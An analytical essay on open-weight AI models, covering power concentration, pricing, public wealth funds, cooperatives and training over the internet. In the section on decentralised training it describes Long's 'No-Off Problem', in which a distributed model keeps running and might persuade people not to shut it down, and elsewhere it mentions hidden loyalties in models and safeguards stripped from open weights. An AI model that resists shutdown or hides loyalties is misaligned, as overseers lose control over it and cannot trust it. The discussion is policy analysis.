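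Having another model may not be enough. Krikorian thinks power is moving to the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can look up, remember and do. The same open model can be used in a nurse's advice line or a telephone scam, depending on the harness. He compares customers of closed harnesses to farmers who bought tractors but could not repair them because the manufacturer controlled the software. A firm might replace Claude in an afternoon and still lose two years of instructions and records its supplier had stored.

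Brookings treats harnesses as an argument for open weights, because a closed provider will build only a limited number of them, while anyone can build one for an open model. But open weights don't retrieve a customer's records from a closed harness. Customers also need to keep their records in a format they can take elsewhere, as Krikorian recommends.

### What competition does to prices

In the advocates' broadest case, the open letter of 24 July 2026 reproduced in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argue that competition stops the gains from AI ending up in a few hands. If many organisations can adapt the same model, they compete to improve it, host it and build products on it. Customers can use a cheap specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when a problem needs one. They can also keep the value of their improvements,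 because they can take an adapted model to another host.

A simple calculation shows how an open model limits prices. A buyer will pay for a closed model only up to this amount:

*highest price = extra value of the closed model + cost of running the open one*

Suppose a closed model does a job worth $100 to a law firm. An open model does it less well, so its work is worth $80, and running it costs $5. The firm can gain $75 by using the open model, so the closed model's owner can charge at most $25. If open developers fell so far behind that their model's work was worth only $20, the limit would rise to $85. If no open model could do the job, the owner could charge up to $100.

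Mozilla's figures suggest that the price difference is large. Krikorian reports that open models do about a third of the world's AI work for about 4% of the money, which means people pay about a twelfth as much per unit of work for open models as for closed ones. If open models instead account for 20% of usage, the figure cited earlier, they pay about a sixth as much. Neither ratio is a precise measure of savings, since people may give open models the easier jobs, and a company that runs a model on its own chips pays no one for the model.

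The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. An outage or a hidden flaw at one provider could affect thousands of businesses at once. Open models give those businesses a fallback, provided the open models don't all share a flaw.

### Permission to do research

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, worries more about who may do research than about prices. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* uses the term "permissioned frontier" for a situation in which scientists increasingly need the consent of a few companies to work with the best AI. Konwinski objects less to the content of Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to decide. He accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but he thinks this is a reason for more researchers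 to examine it, because medicine and aviation became safer when outsiders could find mistakes and challenge assumptions.

Konwinski's precedent is the internet. In its early years, telephone and computer companies had strong reasons to build closed networks, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee created protocols that anyone could use without permission. The comparison supports openness, but a protocol costs almost nothing to copy, and users supply their own computers. By Konwinski's own account, training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and universities can hardly get access to the best systems.

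He therefore proposes a research commons rather than openness at all costs. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it, and it would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale computing. He concedes that it could not match the largest private budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards new methods. The signatories of the July letter also ask for more than open weights. They want the government to expand access to compute for startups and researchers.

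### The same model with a thousand times the chips

Suppose a hospital and a technology company download the same open model, which has 100 billion weights. The hospital has eight Nvidia H100 chips and the company has 8,000. Generating each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. If a chip reaches a tenth of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it produces 500 tokens a second, enough for ten AI workers using 50 tokens a second each.

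| | Hospital, 8 chips | Company, 8,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers running at once | 80 | 80,000 |
| Time to check software for flaws, if the job takes 10,000 worker-hours | About 5 days | 7.5 minutes |
| Chance of solving a problem if every worker tries once and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance | 0.8% | 99.97% |
| Speed on a job if half of it can't be divided among workers | Normal | Just under twice as fast |
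| Time to repeat a training run of GPT-5's size | About 650 years | About 8 months |

For ordinary use, the hospital may not be at a disadvantage. Eighty assistants running continuously could summarise a great many patient records, and the capacity to produce a thousand times as many summaries would not make each one better. The company's advantage is also small when each step of a job has to wait for the one before it.

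The company's advantage over the hospital is overwhelming when they compete at a task that can be divided up. If both are looking for the same software flaw, one to exploit it and the other to repair it, the company will finish when the hospital has barely started. The company can also try a hard problem 80,000 times and keep the one correct answer, as long as it can tell which one is correct. The last row of the table, which relies on Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, matters most in the long run. The two start with equal models, but only the company can train the next one, and it doesn't have to publish it.

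This inequality is central to the sceptics' case. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that even very open AI leaves power with the few companies that control computing, data and the main programming tools. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which Widder co-wrote, repeats the point about compute and adds that free tools can extend a company's influence. PyTorch, which Meta created, is free for any AI developer, but the owner of such a platform can shape the methods and tests that everyone else treats as standard. A company can also publish selected parts of its work, let volunteers improve them and use the improvements in its products.

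This is consistent with the Hugging Face case, in which the company needed to finish one job without a supplier's consent and an open model, GLM-5.2, was enough. Widder, Whittaker and West are concerned with who directs the industry, and the model did not give Hugging Face any more say over that.

### Who profits when models are free

A company can profit from giving a model away. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) lists several reasons why a company might share an idea, one of which is that the idea would make something else the company owns more valuable. A mining company with deposits it can't reach gains from a new extraction method even if competitors copy the method. A software company may give away a program and sell technical support for it.

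Chips and data centres relate to AI models in the same way. When models become cheaper, people use more AI, and every copy of a model needs computing power to run. This may help explain why so many sellers of chips and computing time signed the July letter. The later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists AMD, Intel, Dell and CoreWeave as well as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. Such sellers would do well in a future where model developers lose their profits and chip makers keep theirs.

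Chatham House noted in 2024 that anyone who buys AI services probably pays one of a few providers and, indirectly, one of an even smaller number of cloud companies. Free weights remove most of the payment to the provider but not the payment to the cloud company. Suppose data centre owners raised the law firm's cost of running the open model from $5 to $30. The firm would pay $25 more for each job, and the closed model's owner could raise its price to $50. The open model would still limit prices, but the data centre owners would partly set that limit.

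The signatories have a stronger case when they say that open weights increase competition among clouds. A closed model may be available on only one or two clouds, but a customer can move an open model to any company with suitable machines. This makes it harder for one cloud company to overcharge, but does much less to stop Nvidia from overcharging, since most of those machines contain its chips.

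### How concentrated the open models are

If a few developers made nearly all the open models that people use, open weights would replace one small group with another. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, using Hugging Face's complete record of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of them work for Hugging Face, which gave them more precise data than the public download counts.

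The researchers counted one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Trained annotators recorded details such as size, type and training data for the 200 most popular models of each week, 2,875 models in all.

Raw download counts greatly exaggerate the popularity of old models because automatic software keeps fetching them. For example, a program called vLLM downloads a small Meta model every time its developers test new code. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. For some analyses, they also credited adapted models to the developer of the original.

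They measured concentration partly with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

*H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …*

The index is 1 when one developer has the whole market and 0.25 when four developers have equal shares. Squaring the shares makes the index sensitive to the largest developers. Longpre and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient, which takes equal account of everyone in the market.

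Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion was released with open weights, and thousands of hobbyists began to publish their own versions. The share of downloads from developers outside the top twenty rose from 20% to more than half. The trend partly reversed in 2025, when all the measures of concentration began to rise. In the year to August 2025, China's share of downloads reached 17.1%, ahead of 15.8% for the United States, and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, together had 14%.

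Even so, the market was not very concentrated. The ten leading developers' shares that year, which ranged from 2.2% to 16.4%, imply a concentration index of about 0.05, the same as a market split equally among twenty developers. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated only when the index is above 0.18.

This figure probably understates how much people depend on a few original developers. The 16.4% belongs to lmstudio-community, which mostly repackages other developers' models, often with less precise weights so that people with few chips can run them. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads, but they would have nothing new to repackage if DeepSeek and Qwen stopped publishing. A flaw in an original model could also spread to every version made from it, which weakens the letter's argument about single points of failure.

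In the same study, the average downloaded model grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. Longpre and colleagues infer that a few powerful users moved to huge models while typical developers remained short of computing power. That is plausible, though many small models sort text or search images, tasks that don't require a larger model.

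Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since a company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while a student may download ten and never open them. Longpre and colleagues trust their data for broad trends more than for exact shares. The study also treats a tiny image classifier and a frontier-class language model alike, although the strongest open language models come from only a handful of Chinese companies.

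### Developers can stop publishing

No law or contract requires those companies to continue. Uren quotes Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, who said in late 2025 that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models". Uren suspects that the supply of highly capable open models will soon shrink, because the US and Chinese governments both have reasons to restrict it.

Western developers have changed their policies on openness before. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that its original thinking about openness had been wrong, according to Chatham House. The French company Mistral began in mid-2023 as an open developer, then withheld the weights of its best model, Mistral Large, early the next year. Mistral has since published strong models again, but the company still decides whether to do so.

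If developers stopped publishing new open models, the existing ones would fall behind closed models and gradually lose their effect on prices, because the closed models' extra value over them would grow.

Bostrom wrote in 2017 that a developer might publish freely while AI was weak and stop when it became powerful, which would bring the early benefits of openness without the later dangers. But he pointed out that a developer that can reverse its policy can't reassure anyone that it will share the most valuable AI when it arrives.

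### Monopoly, racing and the runaway leader

Bostrom's paper is also the best-known analysis of how openness affects a race for very advanced AI. By openness he mainly meant publishing source code and research promptly. If everyone has the same methods, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the frontier and one developer is less likely to monopolise the benefits. Bostrom counted this as an advantage and noted that it was one of OpenAI's founding aims. Openness also reduces the chance of a singleton, the single world authority described earlier, which he saw as a possible drawback.

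A closer race makes it harder for the leading developer to put safety first. Suppose a developer has built a powerful AI and needs another six months to make it controllable. With a year's lead, it can wait. If open models trail by four months, they will catch up two months before it finishes, and a less careful developer may go ahead without the safeguards. The same problem arises if a safe version is much slower than an unsafe one. In Bostrom's example, the safe AI runs a hundred times slower, so only a developer with a large lead could use it and stay ahead. In practice, the leader might lose less of its lead by pausing, because some followers may be training on the leader's own answers and would slow down too.

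Openness could favour either established powers or newcomers. If computing is scarce, open methods give more influence to governments and companies that can buy chips, so the distribution of power after advanced AI would resemble the distribution of wealth before it. If chips are plentiful and only one more idea is needed, open methods help small groups. Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers competes with ten laboratories of 10. If each has to discover everything alone, a laboratory's chance of winning might grow with the square of its staff, and the large one would then win 91% of the time. If all the earlier discoveries are public and each researcher is equally likely to have the final idea, the large one would win only half the time, and otherwise the winner would be a laboratory of ten, possibly one that nobody had heard of.

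Published weights should have weaker effects than the openness Bostrom described. A follower can run and adapt a published model without learning how its developer trained it. Followers would learn much more from full open source, but developers are moving away from it. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

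Exclusive weights are only part of the advantage of the runaway leader described earlier. The leader would keep its best model private even if other companies released theirs, so their open models would help only by keeping followers close enough to prevent a runaway from starting. If a law made the leader publish its weights, its rivals would get an equally good AI researcher, but the leader could still run far more copies of it. With a thousand times as many chips as its rivals, it would probably pull ahead again with the next model.

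### Bans and political takeovers

Under a ban, control comes from exclusive legal permission, which open weights don't change. Open weights would make it harder to enforce a ban on models people have already downloaded, because a government could not revoke those copies. The ban would still reach law-abiding businesses and new models. Krikorian argues that a developer's power to revoke access is also limited, because it comes from the developer's contract with customers and so never covered criminals who use someone else's model.

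Open weights could help people resist a takeover if it depended on everyone else having worse AI than the would-be ruler. An opposition party could use an open model to check the advice that the government's AI gave legislators. Researchers could look for hidden loyalties in a published model, although a ministry would probably use a privately retrained version that they could not inspect. A copy of the software that ran a president's robot police would not give citizens robots of their own. And if a state relied on taxes from a few AI companies, free models would make it depend on citizens again only if they shifted profits from those companies back to ordinary taxpayers.

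The table applies the four-part test to each future, with the exclusive advantages it depends on in brackets.

| Future | What open weights prevent | What they weaken | What they do not touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier cut-off (weights) | Loss of work that a published model can do, because nobody can recall the customer's copy | Loss of work that needs a slightly better model, because the customer has a fallback | Loss of abilities that only closed models have, because there is no copy to download |
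| High prices set by a few sellers (weights, partly compute) | Monopoly prices for abilities that open models match, because many companies can host them | Prices for somewhat better models, because buyers compare them with open ones | Prices for entirely new abilities, because buyers have no alternative |
| Runaway leader (weights and compute) | Nothing for certain, because the leader can keep its best model private | The chance that a runaway begins, because followers start closer behind | The leader's chips and secret methods, because published weights contain neither |
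| Legal ban (legal permission) | Complete recall of existing models, because people can keep and share copies | Enforcement against individuals, because small models run on home computers | Limits on businesses and new models, because companies mostly obey the law |
| Capture of profits by chip and cloud owners (compute and income) | Nothing, because every copy needs chips | One cloud company's hold on its customers, because they can move the model | Chip makers' profits, because cheaper models can increase demand for chips |
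| Political takeover (compute and legal permission, sometimes weights) | Nothing for certain, because a ruler can rely on other advantages | Control through biased advice, because opponents can consult another model | Command of police, armies and tax revenue, because weights confer no authority over them |

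## Could shared ownership do what open weights cannot?

Shared ownership could pay people who now own no part of the AI industry and let them block a company's decisions, neither of which open weights can do. Most plans that politicians and AI companies proposed in 2026 would only pay people, and on a modest scale. A more radical idea is a model that strangers train and own together over the internet, but the largest such training run so far used less than a hundredth of the compute of a frontier model.

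### A promise to give away a windfall

The simplest arrangement is a contract. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that an AI company promise, long before it is rich, to give away part of any enormous profit it makes. The company would owe nothing on ordinary profits and a rising share of anything above them, as with income tax. The brackets would depend on the size of the profit relative to world economic output.

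| Slice of one company's yearly profit | Share it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. It would owe 1% of its profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit.

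At today's profits the clause would raise very little. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit. Nvidia earns about $260 billion a year at the pace of its latest quarter and would owe $1.4 billion. A company that earned $1 trillion would owe $8.8 billion, about a dollar for each person on Earth, while ten companies that earned $100 billion each would owe nothing. The clause therefore addresses the case where a single company takes most of the income, and would hardly affect a handful of very profitable ones.

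Signing a windfall clause early is cheap because the windfall will probably never come. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that a company with a 1% chance of such profits would give up about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They think American law allows this, since courts judge a donation by what directors could expect when they approved it. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable then and later earned him $5.3 billion before tax. By the same reasoning, the promise gets more expensive as the windfall gets more likely, so the leading developers have more to lose by signing now than they had in 2019.

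None of them is known to have signed. A company that signed might also move its profits to an affiliate that had not, and O'Keefe and colleagues admit that careful drafting would only partly prevent this. They accept that taxes might be better overall. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle way, for windfalls so large that ordinary taxes may not be enough. The clause's main advantages are that it needs the consent of one company instead of a political majority, and that the money can cross borders. But it gives the recipients no say in what the company does.

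### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund holds shares or other assets for a whole population. Alaska set one up in 1976 with part of its oil revenue, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Norway's oil fund invests only abroad, and the government aims to spend about 3% of it a year. Hill and Menke write in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that the fund is now worth $2.2 trillion and contributes more to the Norwegian budget than oil does.

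An AI fund could work the same way. If AI companies made $1 trillion a year in profit and a fund received 10% of it, the fund would have $100 billion a year to pay out. That is about $290 for each US resident or $12 for each person on Earth. For the fund to pay everyone on Earth $1,000 a year, the companies would have to make about $82 trillion a year in profit, more than two-thirds of the world's current annual output.

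Owning 10% of the shares would not automatically bring in $100 billion, because shareholders receive only what a company pays out, and growing companies tend to reinvest their profits. The fund could sell shares instead, but it would then own fewer. The US government already collects 21% of taxable corporate profit, and raising that rate by ten points would bring in roughly as much as the fund. Shares have an advantage over a tax when a company is valuable but not yet profitable, since a tax on profit would collect nothing from it.

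### The proposals of 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national fund that AI companies would help pay for (The Next Web, 2026). The fund would pass its proceeds directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents this and its other proposals as a way to start a conversation. In Altman's later, more specific version, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would each give the US government 5% of their shares, which Hill and Menke value at about $800 billion in total. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50% stake in the major AI companies, worth about $7 trillion, according to Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026).

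If an American fund followed Norway's rule and spent 3% a year, the payments would be modest:

| Fund | Value | Yearly spending at 3% | Per resident of that country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's oil fund | $2.2 trillion | $66 billion | About $11,800 |
| Altman's 5% | $800 billion | $24 billion | About $70 |
| Sanders's 50% | $7 trillion | $210 billion | About $610 |

Altman's plan would spend the money faster. Hill and Menke calculate that if share prices rose by 10% a year, the government could sell a tenth of the shares each year and raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years. That comes to roughly $400 a year for each American, with nothing left after the tenth year. Hill and Menke want a permanent fund and call both plans inadequate, but they compare the plans with the federal deficit and the cost of Social Security, which are demanding standards for one industry.

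Some companies have begun to act without waiting for a law. In October Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund" for problems that AI causes, and Musk said he would give every American child one share in SpaceX, as Mint's *Safety net cue* reported. These are gifts, so the givers choose the terms. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder to insure them against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

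That suspicion points to the main weakness of these funds, a conflict of interest. A government that owned half of the AI industry would lose money whenever it broke up a company, capped a price or delayed a dangerous model, and whenever open-weight models pushed prices down. Oil creates a similar conflict, but Norway and Alaska already owned or controlled the oil. Cameron objects that technology companies are a poor fit for such a fund. One reason is that engineers can leave a company that the state has partly taken over and start another, whereas an oil field can't move.

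Still, a fund would insure people against capture even if no one managed to prevent it, because it would earn a great deal if a few companies took most of the income. If competition kept AI cheap instead, the fund would earn little, but people would still benefit as customers.

Politicians can also spend the money on something else. Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the dividend in 2016, the state's supreme court upheld the veto, and legislators have argued over the amount nearly every year since. Britain never built a fund from North Sea oil. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* complains that the revenue went on tax cuts for a few, and the British MP Liam Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, wants a National AI Dividend Fund to avoid a repeat. Britain owns no leading AI company, so the fund's money would come from things the state does control. It could charge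 properly for scarce grid connections, keep a stake in companies it finances, and take royalties on public data.

### Countries that do not own the companies

The $100 billion in the example comes to $290 for each American or $12 for each person in the world. Congress could take shares in American companies or tax their profits, but American voters would presumably expect the money to stay in the United States. If it were divided equally among everyone in the world, Americans would keep about 4% of it.

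Malaysia, by contrast, has no claim on the profits AI companies make outside the country. It can tax what they earn there and set conditions on their investments. Google's $15 billion project, for instance, includes about 600 million ringgit for local water supply. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in November that he agreed in principle with Sanders and had told two ministries to study an AI fund for Malaysians, according to Lowyat.NET (2026). He has not explained who would pay for it.

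Malaysia could buy a stake in the companies, but it would need about 1% to receive $290 per resident from the same $1 trillion of profit. At the prices implied by Altman's plan, that would cost around $160 billion, or roughly a third of everything the country produces in a year. Norway can afford such a stake and already owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft through its oil fund. Most countries can't, so a clause providing for payments across borders would matter far more to them than an American fund.

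### Public computers and public models

Scientists whose work the leading companies refuse to support need computing power rather than income, and a government can provide it by buying chips and letting researchers use them. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If it did nothing else, it could repeat a training run of GPT-5's estimated size in about a year. But it has to serve many scientists at once, and the leading companies would have more advanced models by the time the run finished.

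Governments and universities have also built models. A group of Swiss public universities released Apertus in 2025 with its weights, data and code, after training it with about a tenth of GPT-5's estimated compute. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, goes further by publishing its code, data recipes and failed experiments while training is still under way, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Marin's latest model has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Before training it, the team trained four small versions, noticed a sign that the large one might become unstable, and changed the method.

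Anyone can watch Marin and point out a mistake. But according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the run needs 11 large Nvidia systems for about three months, and the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori donated the computing time. Open Athena, the non-profit that helps run the project, has said nothing to suggest that the donors influence the research, but they can decide not to pay for the next model. With a public computer, a minister or a committee has that power, and citizens can object only at an election. In either case, what the project has already published stays public.

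### State shares and cooperatives

Shares can give a government income or control without giving it both. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it could gain from Intel's success but had little power to stop a decision. Two months earlier it had taken a "golden share" in U.S. Steel. That share pays nothing, but it lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad.

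A golden share in an AI company could stop it from selling the model to one buyer or merging with its main competitor. But the president, not the public, would hold the veto, so it would be a poor defence against a political takeover by the president. The US government may not even need shares to stop a company, since it took Fable 5 off the market in June without owning any part of Anthropic.

In a cooperative each member usually has one vote, however much money they put in, so a majority of members can overrule the managers. Raising money is difficult, because outside investors rarely pay for shares that carry no extra votes. To raise $10 billion from its members, a cooperative would need $10,000 each from a million people or $100 each from 100 million, and no AI cooperative has anywhere near 100 million members.

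Businesses could more easily afford to share ownership of a model. Banks jointly owned the payment network Visa until 2007, and hospitals or insurers could own a model in the same way. That would protect them from being cut off or overcharged, but it would not necessarily help anyone else. Shopkeepers, for example, spent years suing Visa over the fees its banks had set.

*Counterweights and Complementarities* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests cooperatives that own data instead of models. Members would pool their data, decide together who may train on it and share the payment. They could refuse to supply data for the next model, but they would have little control over a model already trained on their data. A developer could also turn to public text or the output of other models.

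### The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body that is meant to put the public ahead of the shareholders. At OpenAI this is the original non-profit foundation. After the October 2025 restructuring, the foundation held about 26% of the company and Microsoft held about 27%, but the foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model. At the start, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves.

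OpenAI's board used its power once, under an earlier structure, and failed. On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. Investors had no right to overrule them. But Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who left, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the company's value lay in people and computing contracts that the board did not control.

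Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that the trustees, who own no shares in the company, would come to choose a majority of its board. They could then replace the chief executive against investors' wishes. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The trustees have not yet had a public conflict with the company, so there is no evidence of how they would behave in one.

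Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue directors for failing to balance the two. A citizen harmed by a model would need another legal ground. Foundations and trusts can therefore restrain a chief executive whom staff and investors have already begun to doubt, but they are much weaker against one who has the support of everyone with money at stake.

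### Training a model over the internet

A network of volunteers could do without chief executives and donors if it could train a model on its own machines. The obstacle is slow communication between those machines. When many chips train one model, each uses different text to calculate changes to the weights, and then the chips have to combine their changes. In a data centre they do this several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Over a typical home connection, a single exchange for a model with 671 billion weights would take about eight days and the whole training run about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

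Engineers have found several ways to reduce how much data participants send during training. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which each participant trained alone for 30 steps and then shared only the overall change to its copy of the model. From each block of 4,096 numbers in that change, it sent the 64 largest, each rounded to one of four values. It saved what it left out and added it to the next round. The selection and rounding cut the data 146-fold. With the 30-step wait, each participant sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had shared everything after every step.

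Strangers may cheat, so a checking program also tested whether each participant's changes made the model better. A participant lost points if its changes helped more on random text than on its assigned text, because it had probably copied someone else's work.

Each of those participants needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost far more than a house in many places. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) opened their run to ordinary gaming computers by splitting the model into seven stages, so that each computer holds only one stage and passes its results to the next. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines trained a model called Pluralis-8B, joining a total of 669 times and leaving 607 times. The network got 63% as much training from its chips as a data centre would have.

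| Training run | Weights | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, over the internet | 8.6 billion | About 2.6 × 10²² | About 1/2,600 |
| Covenant-72B, over the internet | 72 billion | About 4.8 × 10²³ | About 1/140 |
| Marin 535B, on donated systems | 535 billion | About 2.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1/24 |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a common test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. *ImportAI 449* describes it as a model you would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Fair Observer's opinion piece *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) therefore goes much too far when it claims that such networks train "frontier-scale" models and have answered every major objection.

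Epoch AI found, however, that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had risen about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because it is unclear where the chips would come from. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, less than a third of GPT-5's estimated total. A network with hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's mining machines could reach the frontier, but Bitcoin pays people to take part.

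More participants also make training less efficient. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result. Large companies can also use the same methods. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish "distributed" training, in which one company links its own sites, from "decentralised" training by a community. They expect distributed training to strengthen the leading companies, which can copy any good idea that decentralised training produces.

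### Who would own a network's model

Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, thinks volunteers alone will never supply enough chips, and that nobody can keep paying for models and giving them away. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes giving contributors a share of the model, in the form of credentials proportional to the computing they supply. Using the model would require credentials, which their owners could sell to customers. The weights would stay scattered across the network, and no one could assemble a full copy for less than it would cost to train the model again.

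Unlike open weights, this would spread income to the contributors but would not let a hospital keep its own copy. The hospital would depend on the network as it now depends on a company. Ownership would also be in proportion to the computing power contributed. If a million people each contributed a gaming chip a tenth as fast as an H100, they would supply the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. A company that joined with one data centre of 300,000 H100s would own three-quarters of the model. Long accepts that large clusters can take part and that their owners would have more influence, but he expects small contributors to keep a meaningful share.

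Someone also has to run the network. In the Pluralis-8B run, a single program called the Authorizer controlled which machines could join and which stage they worked on, and its operator could change the rules during training. Covenant-72B was trained on Bittensor, a network that pays contributors in its own currency. A month after the Covenant-72B paper appeared, Covenant AI left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called the promise that no single entity controls Bittensor "a lie". According to Unchained, he accused Bittensor's founder, Jacob Steeves, of cutting off Covenant's payments and selling currency to put pressure on it. These are one side's allegations in a bitter dispute. If they are true, the builders of the largest model yet trained this way were still subject to the kind of control they had set out to escape,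 because the network had an owner who could stop their income.

Long describes a more serious difficulty in his own paper, the "No-Off Problem". A company can switch off its servers, but a model spread over thousands of machines keeps running as long as enough of them stay connected to hold all its parts. To stop it, nearly everyone would have to leave at about the same time and give up income, and newcomers would have to refuse to take their places. The model might even persuade people to keep it running.

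Long suggests that in an emergency, outsiders could ruin a model still in training by joining the network in large numbers and submitting false results. But this works only if the network is bad at detecting false results, and a network that paid for computing would have a strong incentive to get better at it. After that, he writes, physically disrupting communications might be the only option left. He still thinks such networks would reduce the overall danger, because the public could see how they trained their models and companies wouldn't be racing against each other.

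So far the problem is theoretical, because a government that wanted to end the Pluralis-8B run could have gone to Pluralis, which ran the Authorizer and the machines that saved the model's progress. Long's design would give contributors real independence only once no company held those controls, and a government would then have nobody to go to.

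## Are the dangers of spreading AI worse than the dangers of concentrating it?

Neither danger is clearly worse, and experts who assessed both in late 2025 rated them almost equal. Spreading AI is probably the greater danger for the few abilities that would let one person kill a great many others, such as designing a pandemic pathogen, because defences against them take years to build. For most other abilities, concentration is probably the greater danger. But a single model can have both kinds of ability, so somebody has to decide what to hold back, and making that decision gives them power.

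### How the two dangers trade off

Any measure that keeps a dangerous ability from many people leaves it with the few who already have it. Suppose each group that holds a powerful model has a 1% chance each year of using it for a mass killing that nobody can stop, and a separate 1% chance of trying to seize power. Suppose also that each of the other holders has an even chance of stopping a seizure. With *n* holders:

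*chance of a mass killing = 1 − 0.99ⁿ*

*chance of a successful seizure ≈ n × 0.01 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹*

| Holders | Mass killing within a year | Successful seizure within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 18% | Under 0.0001% |
| 500 | 99% | Practically zero |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is useful. A few well-matched rivals provide most of the protection against a seizure of power, while every extra holder of the strongest models increases the risk of a mass killing. That favours giving those models to several groups but not to everyone.

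The result depends on the rivals acting independently. Five companies that share investors or obey the same government might behave like one. The result also leaves out how spreading AI helps defenders, who might stop many of the attacks.

### The case for restriction

A developer that wrongly keeps a model closed can publish it next year, but one that wrongly publishes it can't take it back. People can remove a published model's safeguards, and thousands of versions without them are already on Hugging Face, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

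The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies. A closed provider that notices a customer planning an attack can cancel the account and call the police, while the developer of an open model would never know. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list this among the main risks of open release. They wrote it for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.ai, which publishes the open GLM models, so acknowledging the risk goes against Z.ai's commercial interest.

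Tse and colleagues add that the danger from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and adapting these models takes so much computing power and skill. This protection weakens as smaller models catch up.

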